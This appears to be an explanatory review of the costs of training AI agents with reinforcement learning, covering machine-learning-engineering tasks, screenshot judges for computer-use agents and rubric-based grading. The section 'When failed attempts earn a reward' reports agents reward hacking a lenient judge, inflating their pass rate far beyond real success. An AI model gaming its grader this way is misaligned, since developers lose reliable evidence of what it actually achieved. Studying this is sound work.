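Zhou and colleagues call training on the full-size tasks infeasible, which seems too strong. Each task had one GPU, so at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour the runs would cost about $21,000 instead of $1,500. That is a lot for a university but not for an AI company. If all the attempts ran in parallel, 100 updates would take about four and a half days instead of eight hours. The actual time would be longer, because each update has to wait for its slowest attempt and some programs train for hours.

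In this design the agent runs its code during the attempt, so most of the expense counts as rollout cost. If the agent instead writes one program and stops, the grader has to run it. The developer still pays for a training run, but the expense counts as grading cost.

### Making the task smaller

According to Zhou and colleagues, earlier projects mostly avoided this computation by fine-tuning on good trajectories, or by training on single steps with proxy rewards computed offline. Both approaches lose some of the benefit of having the current model learn from the results of its own attempts.

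Deleting most of a competition's data would make the runs faster, but it would also change the test set, so the human scores that define the medals would no longer apply. SandMLE therefore builds new tasks with 50 to 200 training examples each. Language models do the work in four roles:

1. The *data strategist* reduces a real competition to its structure, such as the type of data and the number of classes. It moves the task to a new subject, adds a difficulty such as noise, and chooses a hidden rule that connects the data to the correct answers.
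2. The *developer* writes a script that generates the data according to the rule. The script also trains several simple models, whose scores set the thresholds for the medals.
3. The *operations engineer* writes the program that grades submissions.
4. The *technical writer* produces the instructions for the agent and leaves out the answers.

In one case, a competition on recognising animals in photographs became a task on classifying road damage from a moving vehicle, with 147 synthetic images that get blurrier as the vehicle travels. Automatic checks confirm that the scripts run and that the thresholds are in the right order. Of 1,200 candidate tasks, 912 passed, and 848 of those went into training. Because models wrote the tasks, the fixed cost should be far below the $200 to $2,000 that labs typically pay for a human-built task.

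Few early attempts would earn a medal, so the reward includes credit for intermediate milestones. An agent can earn 0.1 for laying out its reasoning in the required format and 0.3 for a valid submission. It earns a further 0.1 for beating the median threshold, 0.2 for bronze, 0.2 for silver and 0.1 for gold. When Zhou and colleagues rewarded only the format and gold, the largest model won medals in three of the 22 test competitions, compared with six under the full reward.

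The datasets shrank by a factor of about 30,000, but execution time fell by a factor of only 14, to 14 seconds. Most of that time is probably overhead, such as loading software, so shrinking the datasets further would save little time.

### Does the skill carry over?

Zhou and colleagues trained three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model on the synthetic tasks and tested them on the full-size competitions in MLE-bench-lite. They compared these models with the untrained models and with versions fine-tuned on 60 trajectories generated by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table shows how many of the 22 competitions each version won a medal in.

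| Model size | Untrained | Fine-tuned | Trained with SandMLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 14 billion | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 30 billion | 3 | 5 | 6 |

The paper reports these as relative gains of 20.3% to 66.9% over fine-tuning. The smallest gain is one extra medal and the largest is two, so chance could account for much of the difference at any one model size. All three models improved, which makes chance a less likely explanation. But 60 trajectories are very few for fine-tuning, and a larger set might have narrowed the gap.

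Small datasets remove part of the skill. With 150 examples, an agent doesn't have to fit the data into memory, test an idea on a sample before committing to a long run, or decide how to divide hours of computing between several models. During training, SandMLE also stops any run after 90 seconds and leaves attempts that exceed the limit out of the update. A run in the final tests may last four hours, but the agent has never been rewarded for using that much time well.

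The reward probably becomes noisier too. If a fifth of the 147 road images are kept for testing, each test image accounts for more than three percentage points of accuracy, so a submission can cross or miss a threshold by chance.

The full-size tests partly answer this worry, since the agents improved on competitions with far more data than they had trained on. One likely reason is that some of what they learned, such as producing a valid submission, does not depend on scale. The largest model's rate of valid submissions rose from 68% to 100%, although the smallest model's fell slightly. But MLE-bench-lite contains the easier competitions, and medal counts don't measure how well an agent manages a long training run.

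Zhou and colleagues also changed the scaffold, the software that controls how the model is prompted and what happens to its code. With the AIRA scaffold, the 14-billion model went from two medals to five and the 30-billion model from four to six. With AIDE, the 14-billion model gained one medal and the 30-billion model gained none.

On MLE-Dojo, a set of 62 further competitions, the trained models ranked higher among human competitors than the untrained ones in all four combinations of model and scaffold. The largest gain was 32.4%, from 29.1 to 38.6 out of 100, and the smallest was from 37.7 to 37.9. The fine-tuned models did worse than the untrained ones in three of the four combinations. Training on small tasks therefore seems to teach something more general than imitation of a few good trajectories, but the size of the gain depends on the scaffold.

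### Training on one step at a time

*AceGRPO* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the competitions at full size but shortens each rollout to one step. In that step, the agent writes a first solution, repairs a broken one or improves a working one. The system runs the code once, computes the reward and stores the result as a possible starting point for later rollouts, so a run that crashes can become a debugging task. The system is more likely to choose starting points where the last group's rewards varied and left room for improvement, because groups with equal rewards provide no training signal.

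This reduces the number of executions per rollout from as many as 20 to one. Cai and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 134 real competitions, with 400 updates of 64 executions each. Training took two days on 16 H200 GPUs, while 80 RTX 4090s, which are consumer cards, ran the agent's code. At assumed rental prices of $3 an hour for an H200 and 40 cents for a 4090, the run cost under $4,000, and executing code accounted for about 40% of that. For software repair at Amazon, the containers for the agents' work and the tests together usually cost less than 4% as much as the GPUs.

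The model won a medal in 52% of MLE-bench-lite competitions, up from 27%, averaged over three evaluations. Ordinary GRPO reached 35% with the same number of updates. Fine-tuning reached 36%, but its examples came from the AceGRPO run, so producing them still required executing code.

These results are not directly comparable with SandMLE's because the scaffolds, time limits and starting models differed. They do show that a university group can train on real competitions. The disadvantage is that each step earns a reward only for its immediate result, so the agent gets no credit for later gains from a step such as investigating the data.

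### Why quick programs win

When executions take very different amounts of time, waiting for all of them leaves expensive machines idle. Developers can avoid this with asynchronous training, which updates the model from whichever results have arrived. Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, found that asynchronous training pushes agents toward programs that run quickly, even when slower ones score higher.

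Suppose an agent is equally likely to write a quick program that takes 10 seconds and a slow one that takes 100. The slow program is better, with an advantage of +1.0 compared with +0.2. (Both are positive because other attempts fail.) Yang and colleagues estimate the number of results of each kind as its probability times the collection period, divided by its duration. Over 1,000 seconds this gives:

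| | Quick program | Slow program |
|---|---|---|
| Results collected | 0.5 × 1,000 ÷ 10 = 50 | 0.5 × 1,000 ÷ 100 = 5 |
| Total effect on the update | 50 × 0.2 = 10 | 5 × 1.0 = 5 |
| Total effect, weighted by duration | 10 × 10 = 100 | 5 × 100 = 500 |

Without a correction, training reinforces the quick program twice as strongly, although the slow one has five times the advantage. The *duration-aware* correction multiplies each result's contribution to the update by the time the program took to run. This cancels the effect of duration, so the slow program gets five times as much reinforcement as the quick one, matching its advantage. In practice, Yang and colleagues divide each duration by the batch's average so that the updates don't become too large.

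The formula assumes that the machines spend equal time on the two programs. If each machine instead chose a program at random, ran it to the end and then chose again, the system would collect about equal numbers of both. The bias arises when the system stops waiting for slow runs. The paper's training procedure does this by starting more programs than it needs and updating the model once 128 have finished. The correction gives slow results more weight, so it can work only if some slow programs finish before quick ones fill the batch.

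The measured effect is modest. In a competition to predict which online requests for free pizza would succeed, the uncorrected agent settled on a simple statistical model that ran in under a second and scored 0.64, while a slower method scored 0.65. With the correction, the agent found slower but better programs, and its best solutions improved by 3.85% on average. Average running time still fell during training, which Yang and colleagues attribute to good programs tending to be fast anyway.

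Partial credit helped much more, improving the best solutions by 22%. A program that fails completely gets −10, while a valid submission gets its actual score, usually between −1 and 1. To distinguish between failures, a second copy of the original model inserts up to seven print statements into the agent's code, such as one reporting that the data has loaded. Each message that appears in the output adds 0.1, so a program that crashes while saving its predictions gets a higher reward than one that cannot open the data. The credit is harder to exploit because the second copy does not change during training. Faking all seven messages would also only raise the reward from −10 to −9.3, far below the score of a valid submission.

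With both methods, a 3-billion-parameter model beat larger models on 8 of 12 Kaggle tasks and scored 22% better on average than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model from 2024. But Yang and colleagues trained a separate copy for each task, which took one to three days on eight GPUs, and chose tasks on which the small model could already produce valid submissions. The result shows that training can find good solutions to a known problem, but not that the agent became better at machine learning in general.

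### When one grade costs ten dollars

Giving every run the same amount of time would remove the timing bias. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, where they trained a model to propose improvements to the training of a small language model. Another model turned each proposal into code, which trained the small model for 25 minutes. According to *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), the experiment used eight GPUs per idea and ran 1,024 GPUs at once to grade a batch.

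Each grade therefore took 3.3 GPU-hours, or about $10 at the assumed $3 an hour. Writing the idea took at most 8,192 tokens, which would cost 12 cents at $15 per million. Grading cost about 80 times as much as generating the idea, not counting the work of turning it into code. A larger test model would raise the ratio, so testing every idea at full scale is infeasible for research on frontier models.

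The average reward rose during training, but the best ideas did not improve, because the model settled on a few that were easy to implement. Equal running times did not remove this preference for simple ideas. One likely reason is that ideas whose code failed earned no reward, so simple proposals that always ran were a safe choice. Si and colleagues had more success with evolutionary search, in which a model proposes variations on earlier ideas but is not itself trained. The search cut the time needed to train the small model to a set standard from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, compared with 2.1 minutes for human experts.

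Developers can also try to predict which ideas will work. In *Verify Less, Evolve More*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a critic to predict whether a proposed change to a machine-learning program will make the result better, worse or leave it the same. The critic makes 16 predictions for each proposal. If at least 13 agree, the majority prediction sets the reward. Otherwise, the system runs the code. This was necessary for 36.3% of proposals, so 10,000 executions allowed about 110 training updates instead of 40.

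The critics picked the correct outcome out of three only 61–63% of the time, although they should be more accurate when their verdicts agree. The smaller model still scored 25.2 when trained this way, compared with 19.6 when trained with the same number of executions and no critic. The larger model scored 24.6, compared with 19.3.

Bai and colleagues caution that making 2.75 times as many updates per execution does not mean a 2.75-fold saving in time or computing, because the critic also has to run. Training and testing the critics also required data from about 28,000 executed proposals, while one training run saved about 18,000 executions. The critic therefore yields a net saving in executions only from the second run onward, and only if it stays accurate as the agent's proposals change.

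## Computer use: judging hundreds of screenshots

A computer-use agent operates ordinary software through the screen. It receives a screenshot and an instruction, such as to file an expense claim. It then clicks, types or scrolls, gets a new screenshot, and repeats this until it declares the task finished. On OSWorld, a widely used set of desktop tasks, agents needed about 30 steps per task. Its successor, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), has 108 workflows that take a person a median of 1.6 hours, and Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 actions per workflow.

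Developers can grade such an attempt in two ways. A rule is a program that checks the application's state afterwards, for example by reading a cell in a saved spreadsheet. A model judge looks at the screenshots instead. The rule costs almost nothing to run, but somebody must write one for every task. The judge needs little preparation for a new task, but grading each attempt costs money, and the cost grows with the number of screenshots.

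### Rules that read the application's state

Much of the work in writing a grading rule is getting access to the application's state. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang et al., 2026) points out that each application needs its own parser or a purpose-built imitation, and that an update to the application can break the parser. On live websites, the correct answer can also change, for example when a task asks for a company's chief executive and the company has since appointed a new one.

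Long tasks raise the fixed cost further. *OSWorld 2.0* uses 31 custom-built websites, because real ones change their layout and block bots, and has an average of 27 checks per task. Two people completed each task, and several AI agents attempted it to expose loopholes and cases where a correct solution scored too low. For a task of median length, the two human attempts alone take over three hours in total, or about $320 at $100 an hour. Rules still could not check some results, such as whether an email suits its context, so model judges supply 11.5% of the total score.

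Rule-based grading also rejects successful attempts. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma et al., 2026) re-examined 150 attempts that five benchmarks had recorded as failures and found 23 of the verdicts wrong. In 16 cases the agent had succeeded, and in seven the task was broken. One OSWorld task, for example, asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery information. OSWorld's rules had rejected valid solutions in 8 of 57 cases, while WorkArena's rules, which check records in business software, had no detected errors in 24 cases. The audit covered only recorded failures, so it doesn't show how often rules accept failed attempts.

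Rules may be getting easier to write. In *CUA-Gym* (2026), coding agents write the instruction, starting state and reward function together, which previously took human experts. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) describes training on synthetic applications whose state a program can set, inspect and reset. This approach works well where developers can build the application or access its internal state, but it cannot produce a rule for a task like "draw a picture", which has no fixed set of correct results.

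### What a judge has to read

People can grade almost any attempt, but slowly. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) needed about 800 hours of human work to label 1,019 trajectories for *OSReward*, with three readers for each and further review of the difficult ones. They calculate that a modest training run of 200 updates, each with 16 attempts at 16 tasks, needs 51,200 verdicts. At the same rate, people would need about 40,000 hours to produce them.

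Sun and colleagues put the cost of those verdicts at about $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $2,300 with GPT-5.5, or roughly 8 and 4.5 cents per verdict. Whether that is expensive depends on how much the agent costs to run. In *OSWorld 2.0*, one attempt by a leading model cost between $22 and $76, so an 8-cent verdict would add very little. Academic groups usually train much smaller agents. In Wan and colleagues' experiments, an attempt had at most 15 actions, each with up to 13,000 input tokens. At public prices for models that size, an attempt would cost less than a cent, not counting the virtual machine, so an 8-cent verdict would cost over eight times as much as the attempt.

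These verdicts are also cheap because the judges saw only the last five screenshots, along with a text record of the agent's actions and reasoning. Varying the number of screenshots from one to 16 made little difference to accuracy, whereas removing the text lowered it by 7.2 percentage points. The judges therefore relied heavily on the agent's own account, and they accepted failed attempts about three times as often as they rejected successful ones. On 284 especially difficult trajectories, the best judge was right 69.7% of the time, no better than marking every attempt as a failure.

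A judge can become less accurate when it sees more screenshots at once. Wan and colleagues took 123 trajectories in which a single screenshot was enough to determine whether the attempt succeeded, and always showed the judge that screenshot. As they added others from the same trajectory, the judge's F1 score fell from 68 to 61. (F1 runs from 0 to 100 and combines precision, the share of accepted attempts that succeeded, with recall, the share of successful attempts that the judge accepted.) Adding meaningless images of the same size caused no similar drop, so the competing content was responsible rather than the length of the input.

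### How SeekJudge works

SeekJudge separates finding the decisive screenshot from reading it. One model with 9 billion parameters plays four roles:

1. *Condense* compares the screenshots before and after each action, and writes a few lines about what changed.
2. *Ground* looks at the screenshot before the action and identifies what the agent acted on, so that a click at position (128, 453) becomes a click on a particular button.
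3. *Seek* reads the timeline made of these two kinds of entry. If the text is enough for a verdict, it gives one. Otherwise it picks a screenshot and asks a specific question about it.
4. *Analyze* opens that one screenshot and answers the question in text, which Seek adds to its notes.

Seek and Analyze can alternate for up to eight rounds. Suppose the task is to make the title on the third slide red. The timeline might show that the agent selected a title and chose red, but not which slide was open. Seek could then request the slide number from the screenshot taken just after the change. No role processes more than two images at a time.

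At the end, the model scores the trajectory from 0 to 100 on seven dimensions, such as how much of the task the agent completed and how reliable the evidence of success is. It also puts each step into one of nine classes, such as "milestone" or "wrong action", which are worth between −0.15 and +0.15. For training, a small statistical model combines five of the seven scores into a trajectory score, and the reward is

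reward = trajectory score + 2 × average step score

Failed attempts can therefore receive different rewards, as they can with SWE-RM's scores. Wan and colleagues also tried giving each step its own advantage, but found no consistent benefit.

Training the judge also takes compute. Larger models judged about 11,000 trajectories to produce its training examples, and fine-tuning took 41 hours on eight GPUs. That is less than twice the GPU-hours of one of the paper's reinforcement learning runs, which took about a day on eight faster GPUs. Once trained, the same judge can be used for many tasks and runs.

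### Judging while the agent waits

The GPUs that run the agent are idle while an application carries out an action, such as loading a page. SeekJudge runs Condense and Ground in these gaps, since they need only the screenshots and the action from a single step. By the time the agent stops, most of the timeline is ready and only the search remains, whereas a judge that starts after the attempt ends adds its whole running time to the wait.

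Wan and colleagues trained the same agent with and without this overlap and measured the average time per round of interaction between agent and application. Without overlap, a round took 58.5 seconds, including 18.3 seconds of overhead, most of it spent waiting for the judge. With overlap, a round took 48.8 seconds, including 7.9 seconds of overhead. The overhead fell by 57% but the whole round by only 17%, because the agent and the applications needed about 40 seconds either way. If a round is one action and every attempt used all 15 actions, overlap would save about three hours over 75 updates.

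The overlap does not reduce computing, and it helps only if hardware would otherwise sit idle. A developer who already fills the gaps with other attempts has less spare capacity for judging. Even with the overlap, overhead took 16% of the round. Running software tests took 4% of an attempt's time at Huawei, by comparison.

### Cheaper and dearer judges

Wan and colleagues compare SeekJudge with two earlier judges. CUAJudge, from *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents* (2026), lists the task's key requirements, selects the relevant screenshots and reads them together. OS-Themis, which Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) introduced in a paper of the same name, picks out milestones in the trajectory and checks each of them. Another role looks for gaps in the evidence before the final verdict. Checking only milestones saves money and improves accuracy, which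 fell from 88.0% to 83.3% when Li and colleagues checked every step instead.

For a trajectory with 52 images, the largest single request was about 12,000 tokens for SeekJudge, 48,000 for OS-Themis and 80,000 for CUAJudge. From these measurements, Wan and colleagues estimate that CUAJudge would fill a 128,000-token context window at about 90 images, OS-Themis at 160 and SeekJudge at 700. By these estimates, only SeekJudge could handle the 318 actions of a typical attempt at *OSWorld 2.0* without a larger window.

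SeekJudge was also the cheapest judge at every length. The most expensive, an agentic judge built on OpenAI's Codex and GPT-5.5, cost about a hundred times as much. On CUAStepBench, a set of 278 difficult trajectories that Wan and colleagues labelled by hand, the Codex judge scored an F1 of 77.9, compared with 74.2 for SeekJudge. The cost comparison uses public token prices and treats repeated input as free, so a developer's actual GPU bill could differ.

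Sun and colleagues cut costs more simply by training a 9-billion-parameter model, OS-Shepherd, to judge attempts from the last few screenshots and the text record. It would grade their 51,200 attempts for about $68, or about 0.13 cents each. It judged 86.1% of their full set correctly, compared with 89.7% for Claude Opus 4.8. On the difficult cases, OS-Shepherd was right 60.2% of the time and Opus 69.7%. On CUAStepBench, OS-Shepherd's F1 was 68.4, about six points below SeekJudge's.

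A larger judge may add little to training. Li and colleagues used OS-Themis to train two small agents on Android tasks, once with an 8-billion-parameter judge and once with a 235-billion-parameter judge. The smaller agent improved from 45.3% to 50.9% with the small judge and to 51.3% with the large one. The larger agent improved from 47.6% to 53.4% with the small judge and to 54.7% with the large one. With a simpler judging method, even the large judge raised the smaller agent's score by less than a percentage point, so how the judge examines the evidence seems to matter more than its size.

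### Training on the judge's reward

Wan and colleagues trained two agents, UI-TARS-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, on three OSWorld domains: the Chrome browser, the presentation program Impress, and operating system tasks. Each domain had 12 to 24 training tasks and 12 to 23 test tasks. They did a separate training run for each combination of agent, domain and reward, and used OSWorld's rules to measure success in every case. The table gives the average percentage of attempts that succeeded.

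| Reward used in training | UI-TARS, training tasks | UI-TARS, test tasks | Qwen3-VL, training tasks | Qwen3-VL, test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 46.6 | 22.9 | 56.2 | 30.2 |
| SeekJudge | 38.9 | 28.0 | 48.9 | 31.6 |
| CUAJudge | 37.7 | 24.5 | 45.5 | 25.1 |
| OS-Themis | 17.6 | 22.5 | 42.8 | 25.6 |

On the test tasks, agents trained with SeekJudge scored an average of 3.3 percentage points higher than agents trained on rules, with a standard error of 1.15. They did better in five of the six combinations of agent and domain. The gain is more impressive because the test was scored by rules, which should favour agents trained on rules. The result also counts against the claim in *CUA-Gym* that noise from model judges destabilises training, at least for a judge as good as SeekJudge.

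The standard error reflects how much results vary when the same training run is repeated, but not how much they depend on the choice of tasks. In a domain with only 12 test tasks, each worth eight percentage points, a different set of tasks could produce a noticeably different gap.

The small training sets may also explain part of the advantage. Each task came up 25 to 50 times during a run, often enough for an agent to memorise solutions. Agents trained on rules did best on the training tasks but worse than SeekJudge's agents on new ones, as one would expect if they had memorised more. With thousands of training tasks, agents trained on rules might do as well on new tasks as SeekJudge's.

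SeekJudge still depended partly on OSWorld's rules, because Wan and colleagues fitted the statistical model behind its trajectory score to about 1,000 attempts that the rules had labelled. They repeated one experiment, UI-TARS on Impress, with a version fitted to other labelled trajectories. Test success was 36.5%, compared with 38.8% for the original version and 30.4% for the rules. This suggests that the method can work in an application without rules, but the evidence comes from one agent in one domain.

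The largest gap in the evidence is that the experiment doesn't show whether a judge can replace rules when an agent takes hundreds of steps, because Wan and colleagues stopped attempts after 15 actions in training and 25 in testing.

### When failed attempts earn a reward

To check for reward hacking, Wan and colleagues graded every training attempt by Qwen3-VL with both the judge and OSWorld's rules. Hacking would make the pass rate rise faster under the judge than under the rules. With CUAJudge as the judge, the pass rate rose by 30.1 percentage points under the judge but only 5.1 under the rules, so most of the apparent progress was probably false. With SeekJudge, the increases were 13.7 and 9.5 points. Some of the remaining 4.2-point gap may be correct work that failed the rules, but the runs lasted only 75 updates, and longer training would give an agent more time to find the judge's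 weaknesses.

SeekJudge leaves room for such exploitation, since 31% of the attempts it accepted on CUAStepBench had failed. A human expert who judged the same trajectories without seeing the labels reached an F1 of 82.2, eight points above SeekJudge, and 20% of the attempts the expert accepted had failed. The benchmark favours unclear cases, so both should do better on ordinary attempts.

Li and colleagues use a simple model to show why accepting failures is so harmful. Let p be the agent's success rate, ρ the share of successes that the judge accepts, and α the share of failures it accepts. The average reward is then

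α + (ρ − α) × p

Training can raise this average only by raising p, and the incentive to do so is proportional to ρ − α. Accepting one more failure in a hundred therefore weakens the incentive as much as rejecting one more success in a hundred. But most attempts at a hard task are failures, so a small α can still produce many false rewards. The share of accepted attempts that really succeeded is

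p × ρ ÷ (p × ρ + (1 − p) × α)

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the Universal Verifier, which aims to keep α low by using more compute on each attempt. It scores every screenshot for relevance to each rubric item, then examines the most relevant ones. A typical trajectory of 47 screenshots took 65 model calls, 47 of them for the relevance scores, so longer trajectories cost more to grade. *VeriCUA* (2026), a judge that gathers evidence with tools, also makes tens of calls per trajectory. The Universal Verifier took an expert three weeks to design. An AI research agent that started without the expert's prompts reached about 70% of the expert version's quality in roughly a day.

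On one set of web tasks, the Universal Verifier accepted 68% of successes and 1% of failures, so ρ − α was 0.67. An older judge that reads all the screenshots together accepted 76% of successes and 45% of failures, so its ρ − α was 0.31. On a second set, the Universal Verifier accepted 69% of successes and 8% of failures. At those rates, if an agent succeeded on 5% of its attempts, about two thirds of the rewarded attempts would be failures. A success rate that low is realistic for long tasks. In June 2026, the three open-weight models tested on *OSWorld 2.0* each completed less than 5% of its tasks.

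## Long written answers: paying for every rubric criterion

A program can often check an agent's spreadsheet edits, but not whether a literature review is thorough or medical advice is sound. To train agents on this kind of work, developers usually give a model judge a rubric, and the judge checks each answer against every criterion, so each attempt needs several verdicts instead of one.

### From rubric to reward

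*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent that searches the web and scientific papers and writes a report with citations. The paper gives two reasons why such reports are hard to grade. Research questions often leave open what a good answer should contain, so there is no single correct answer to compare with. Assessing a report also takes up-to-date outside knowledge, which a judge may lack. A rubric can supply some of that knowledge, for example by naming the trial that a report on a drug should discuss.

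The judge gives each criterion a verdict of 0, 0.5 or 1, and the reward is

reward = sum of (weight × verdict) ÷ sum of the positive weights

Suppose a rubric gives 3 points for stating the trial's result, 2 for covering side effects and 1 for saying who funded the trial, and takes off 2 for a citation that doesn't support its claim. A report that states the result, half covers the side effects, omits the funding and includes one unsupported citation scores (3 + 1 + 0 − 2) ÷ 6, or 0.33.

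Training with the least specific rubrics may improve a model very little. Shao and colleagues compared three kinds of rubric over 500 training steps, starting from a model that averaged 54.7 out of 100 on four benchmarks. Using one general grading prompt for all questions raised the average to 54.8. Rubrics that a model wrote for each question without a web search raised it to 55.6, and rubrics based on a web search raised it to 56.7.

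Specific rubrics are cheap when a model writes them, but experts charge far more. *R2-Write* (2026) reports $81 for writing rubrics and 580 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning. In *EvoRubric* (2026), rubrics from GPT-4.1 cost about $186 per training run.

### Counting the judgements

In a sample from RaR-Science, a collection of science questions with rubrics, questions have an average of 7.5 criteria. If a developer draws 64 answers to one question, the judge has to give about 480 verdicts. Judging the 5.3 million answers that DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero the same way would take about 40 million verdicts.

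Grading N rollouts on R criteria generally takes N × R verdicts, but some methods need far fewer or far more. *EvoLM* (2026) compares several methods. Scoring each answer as a whole takes N judge calls, while writing a separate rubric for every rollout takes N². With 64 rollouts, the first takes 64 calls and the second takes 4,096.

These calls also take time. *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) reports that computing rewards took a substantial share of the time spent training an 8-billion-parameter model to answer health questions, partly because of delays at the judge's provider, as in *Silence the Judge*. With fixed rubrics, 500 steps took 25 hours. Two methods that revised the rubrics throughout training needed an estimated 51 and 60 hours. But the faster of these reached a higher score after 250 steps, or 22.5 hours, than the fixed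 rubrics did after 500. Slower grading can therefore reduce total training time if the model learns enough from each grade.

Revising rubrics need not add many judge calls either. *RARE* (2026) trained models on open-ended tasks for animation and live action, and three runs with fixed rubrics took 85,504 judge calls. Revising the rubrics for each type of task added 0.3% to that number, and revising them for individual examples added 7.8%.

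### Reading the verdict from inside a small model

A judge that writes its verdicts has to generate text for every criterion. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this with a method similar to the probes in *PAIR*:

1. A model with 1.7 billion parameters reads the question, the answer and one criterion.
2. The system takes the model's hidden state after the last token, a long list of numbers that represents what it has read.
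3. A linear classifier multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the answer meets the criterion.
4. The reward is the average of these probabilities, weighted by the importance of the criteria.

Only the classifier needs training. Xie and colleagues had GPT-4o label 500 answers, which gave them 3,766 criterion labels for about $2.43.

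The small model seems to contain more information about answer quality than its written verdicts show. On a fixed set of answers, agreement with GPT-4o, measured from 0 to 1, was 0.44 for the written verdicts and 0.84 for the classifier. When the written verdicts were wrong, they were usually too lenient. For example, one criterion required an answer to name nuclear fusion as the source of a star's energy and explain how fusion releases energy, but the model accepted an answer that only named fusion.

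Xie and colleagues then used each judge to train a 4-billion-parameter model on 1,600 science questions, with four answers per question. GPT-4o scored the trained models on 100 other questions.

| Judge used in training | Final rubric score |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.232 |
| Classifier on a 0.6-billion-parameter model | 0.562 |
| Classifier on a 1.7-billion-parameter model | 0.643 |
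| Classifier on a 4-billion-parameter model | 0.588 |
| Classifier on an 8-billion-parameter model | 0.506 |
| Written verdicts from an 8-billion-parameter model | 0.594 |

Judging time was 2.33 hours with the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, compared with 24.98 hours with the written verdicts. Total training time fell much less, from 11.2 hours to 8.9, because many judge calls ran in parallel and the rest of the training took as long as before.

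The higher score is weaker evidence for the classifier than the saving in time. With 100 test questions, the margins of error for 0.643 and 0.594 overlap widely. GPT-4o also labeled the classifier's training data and graded the test, so the classifier had learned the test grader's preferences, while the 8-billion-parameter judge had not. Human readers preferred the classifier-trained model in 72 of 100 comparisons, but these were with the untrained model, not the model trained on written verdicts.

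Another surprise is that the larger classifiers did worse, even though they agreed with GPT-4o slightly more often on the fixed set of answers. Xie and colleagues found that, in a sample from late in training, the largest one gave almost every answer a reward close to 1, so the rewards barely distinguished good answers from bad ones. GRPO probably made this worse, because dividing by a standard deviation of about 0.0005 turns even meaningless differences in reward into full-sized updates. As with SWE-RM, a grader's accuracy on a fixed set was a poor predictor of how well it worked in training.

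A classifier saves little money at this scale. The run produced about 25,600 answers, and GPT-4o could have graded them all for about $124 at the price of the original labels. Grading 5.3 million answers of similar length would cost about $26,000, so a classifier would save much more. But a new subject may need new labels. A classifier trained on science scored 0.72 on medical rubrics, compared with 0.78 for one trained on medicine.

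These were single answers of at most 1,536 tokens, written without tools. The experiment doesn't show whether a small model's hidden state can also capture the quality of a long report, or of the trajectory that produced it.

### One call for the whole rubric

A judge that grades one criterion at a time has to reread the answer for each one. Developers can avoid this by putting all the criteria in a single call. Suppose a rubric has ten criteria of 50 tokens each, the judge writes 100 tokens about each one, and output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens. A single call then costs 43% less than ten separate calls for a 500-token answer, and 81% less for a 5,000-token report.

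In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured what developers lose by putting all the criteria in one call. They trained two small models on medical and science questions, using a judge with either 3 billion or 20 billion parameters, and tested the trained models on four benchmarks. The single call led to a better score in only 6 of 16 comparisons. It made the judges less accurate in 7 of 8 settings, and in all 8 it increased the share of groups in which every answer earned the same reward. The smaller judge also became more lenient, especially on criteria near the beginning and middle of the rubric.

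But the trained models' scores fell only slightly, by an average of 1.2 points out of 100 with the smaller judge and 0.4 with the larger one. Many of the individual differences were no bigger than the variation between repeated runs. For a developer with a capable judge and long answers, losing less than half a point to save up to four fifths of the grading cost looks worthwhile.

Putting the answer before the criterion in the prompt may give most of the saving without the loss, because the software that runs the judge can then process the answer once and reuse that work for every criterion. The prompt for Xie and colleagues' classifier has this order.

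For short answers, the judge's explanations cost more than the repeated reading. The judge commonly writes a critique and then a verdict. When Zhang, Li and colleagues asked for the verdict alone, the trained model did better in eight comparisons, worse in seven and equally well in one, so the critiques seem to have added nothing. Asking for the verdict before the critique gave the best result in 12 of 16 cases. But a language model writes in order, so a critique cannot change a verdict that comes before it. A developer could therefore ask for both, stop the judge after the verdict and pay for almost none of the explanation.

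Replacing true-or-false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10 is another inexpensive improvement. This produced better models in 10 of 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight that used the larger judge. The ratings were not consistently more accurate, but they left fewer answers tied on reward.

### How large a judge is needed

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *QUBRIC*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model at Amazon with three different judges and kept everything else the same.

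| Judge used in training | ArenaHard, difficult prompts | ArenaHard, creative writing | PLawBench (legal reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 68.6 | 34.4 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion parameters | 71.9 | 38.5 | 42.8 |
| Qwen3, 235 billion parameters | 71.2 | 39.5 | 41.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.4 | 37.6 | 41.3 |

The model trained with the smallest judge did best on two of the three measures. The model trained with Sonnet 4.6 did not come first on any of them, even though Sonnet 4.6 was also the evaluation judge, which should have favoured that model.

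One likely reason is that the rubrics contained most of the knowledge needed for grading. *QUBRIC* contrasts a criterion that requires a scientifically accurate explanation of why water expands when it freezes with one that only requires the answer to mention hydrogen bonding. A judge must know the science to apply the first, but almost any judge can apply the second. Four judges' agreement with a reference judge averaged 0.72 on criteria that stated the answer and 0.61 on criteria that left it to the judge, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, although only 59 verdicts were of the vaguer kind. Writing specific criteria is thus another way to spend more before training and less on each grade.

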